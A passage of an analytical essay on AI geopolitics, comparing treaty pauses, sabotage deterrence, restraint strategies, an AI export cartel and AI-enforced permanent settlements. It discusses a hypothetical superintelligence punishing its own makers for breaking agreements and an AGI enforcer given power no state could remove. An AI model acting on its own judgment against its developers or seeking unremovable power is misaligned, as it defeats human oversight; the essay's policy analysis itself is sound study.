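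They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, some other developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that refused to join. If necessary, it would also disrupt their projects, so sabotage would become a way to enforce shared rules.

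Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead in AI and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. Dodge and Hochberg think a pause would favour China because the United States would lose that lead. They also argue that detecting violations isn't enough. Between the world wars, other countries knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it.

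How much a pause would help China depends partly on the limit it sets on training. If states could train models up to the current American level but no further, China could close its gap of about seven months while American companies waited. Under the MIRI draft, China couldn't legally train a new model as large as the best American ones, but American companies could probably keep using many of the models they already had. The United States would also keep far more chips to run them on. If every state complied, this limit would preserve much of the American lead, though it would stop the lead from growing through new AI systems. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is much stronger if China cheats, because a secret Chinese project could overtake American companies that obeyed the rules.

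The draft offers smaller countries safety but little influence. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, which might later admit states with significant power over AI. Countries outside the council would depend on it for access to advanced computing. Countries could also still use existing AI to outgrow one another during a halt, so a halt would protect a trailing state from a sudden collapse in its share of power but not from a slow decline.

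### Restraint, resilience and an AI cartel

Some researchers want to stabilize the rivalry without limiting AI progress. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that neither appeared to be trying to subjugate the other. Each would watch the other's progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and keep a wide range of ways to retaliate.

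Mazarr's plan protects states' survival by making their societies harder to defeat, but a trailing state would give up its veto, and its share of power would then depend on how well it competed. If both countries kept up, power would stay divided, perhaps for a long time. If one fell behind despite its investments, it would have no compensation and no way to stop the other. Mazarr considers a decisive lead unlikely, but the gradual advance he expects could still leave a country with very little.

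The AGI Rideout strategy reflects a similar choice. Its aim is to avoid disaster and give leaders as many options as possible in a world with advanced AI. Frelinger and Mueller say it is a strategy neither for winning the race nor for restricting its pace. The United States would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy would help a country survive a rival's lead, but it doesn't specify how large that lead should be. It would work better for rich countries, which can afford spare data centres and new defences.

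Vaynman and Volpe think states could agree on something narrower, and propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI. For example, members could require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or explain their decisions in a form that people can check. States could then see more clearly what their rivals were building, and might later agree to limit the most dangerous weapons.

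The cartel would set stricter conditions for outsiders than for members. Vaynman and Volpe compare it to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates rules for nuclear exports. India couldn't buy sensitive nuclear technology from the group's members until it obtained a disputed exemption in 2008. An AI cartel could likewise protect its members' shares while making it harder for other countries to catch up. Members could keep competing for better AI, since the rules would apply to its use in weapons.

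Vaynman and Volpe's conditions for a workable cartel pose a serious problem for MAIM. A state that cheats must not be able to hide its advantage for long or gain too much from it, and the first state to build AGI must not gain a massive ability to eliminate its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM because they feared such an advantage, so on this account the cartel could survive only if that fear was largely mistaken. A broader agreement might still be possible if inspections and off-switches made cheating very difficult, but it would have to do much more than the cartel to overcome the temptation to cheat.

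### Punishment by a future superintelligence

Most treaties rely on their members to punish cheating. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that a superintelligence could do this instead. States and companies would publicly declare that anyone who broke an agreement on AI should lose more than they gained from breaking it. The declaration would probably enter the training data of future AI systems. If one of these systems became superintelligent and shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward the people who had built it in breach of the agreement.

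The size of the penalty matters because the cheat can't be sure how its AI will behave. Suppose a successful breakout is worth *G*, and the AI has a probability *q* of enforcing the agreement. If the cheat would lose only its gains, then breaking out still has a positive expected value whenever *q* is below 1. If it would also suffer a penalty of 2*G*, breaking out is worthwhile only when

(1 − *q*)*G* > 2*qG*,

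which means that *q* is below one third. A government could therefore be deterred even if it thought its AI would probably take its side.

But a government planning a breakout would try to build an AI that obeyed it and ignored earlier promises. Manheim replies that such a system would be untrustworthy and therefore disastrous for its makers. Even if so, this would not deter a government that believed its engineers could control the system. He presents the idea as a small shift in incentives that would support other agreements, and acknowledges that it wouldn't be enough to ensure safety.

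The proposal would also protect whatever division of power the states agreed on, fair or not. If a trailing state signed a poor deal under pressure and later broke it, an AI that punished treachery might side with the leading state. Manheim leaves the rules for states and companies to negotiate.

### Whether AI could make a settlement permanent

A more ambitious idea is to build an AI system to enforce a settlement. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that an AI-run institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. Human institutions change as their founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. An AI system doesn't have to age, and computers can preserve a detailed record of its goals almost perfectly by correcting errors. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create the institution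 and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden and his co-authors think little on Earth could remove it.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* outlines how a lasting settlement might work. People would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it and give the AGI enough power to do so. They would store copies of the system in several places, so that nobody could easily destroy them all. As newer versions learned and changed, people would reload the original to check that the new ones still followed the constitution.

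Copying could make failures from random errors very rare. If each of five copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that a majority would be corrupted at once would be about one in 100,000. But the copies would share any mistake in the original. If its makers had unknowingly trained it to pursue the wrong goals, the safeguards would preserve those goals. Current methods can't reliably rule out this kind of mistake.

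The AGI would also have to apply the constitution to inventions and conflicts that its drafters had never imagined, and a long series of reasonable interpretations might change the arrangement a great deal. A group that never changed could also fall behind rivals that adapted. The institution could prevent this only by staying stronger than everyone else, so an enforcer able to bind both the United States and China would have something very close to the strategic monopoly that MAIM is meant to prevent.

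These objections weaken the claim about millions of years more than the claim that a long settlement is possible. An institution with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century but almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years. A century would still be much longer than the naval treaties of the 1920s lasted.

An enforcer could solve the commitment problem for a trailing state. A leading state's promise of 40 per cent would be believable if neither state had the power to break it. But the enforcer would have to be reliable before the trailing state lost its leverage, and strong enough to restrain a superintelligence that the states had not yet allowed anyone to build. The states might address this by using the AI from each stage of a slow recursion to supervise the next, though an early mistake could then carry through to the end.

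The same technology could preserve a very unequal division. How unequal it was would depend largely on how the states chose the shares, as this comparison shows. All figures are approximate, and the output figures use market exchange rates.

| Basis for dividing future resources | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI supercomputers in Epoch's 2025 survey | 75% | 15% | 10% |
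| Economic output | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |

The United States would get five times as much as China on the first basis and about a quarter as much on the last. States that could sabotage a recursion would help choose the formula, but most of the countries in the last column could not sabotage one. Two superpowers could therefore reach a stable settlement, acceptable to both, that permanently gave most of humanity very little.

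A settlement that guaranteed the survival of states might also keep their governments in power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". If an enforcer treated the overthrow of a government as a threat to the treaty, it could protect that government from its own citizens. Even a halt carries some of this danger. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in as medium under both a halt and the threat of sabotage.

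Wildeford and Delaney's concern about locking in the current balance of power applies better to an enforced settlement than to MAIM itself. Sabotage alone couldn't lock it in, but an AI that enforced agreed shares could, and it would block good changes as effectively as harmful ones.

The states could reduce this risk by agreeing to review the terms every twenty years, for example, or by letting excluded countries join later. But each review would reopen the bargaining, and if the leading state had grown stronger by then, it would demand a larger share. If the enforcer instead blocked any change that a member opposed, the states that benefited from an unfair division could keep it for as long as the enforcer lasted.
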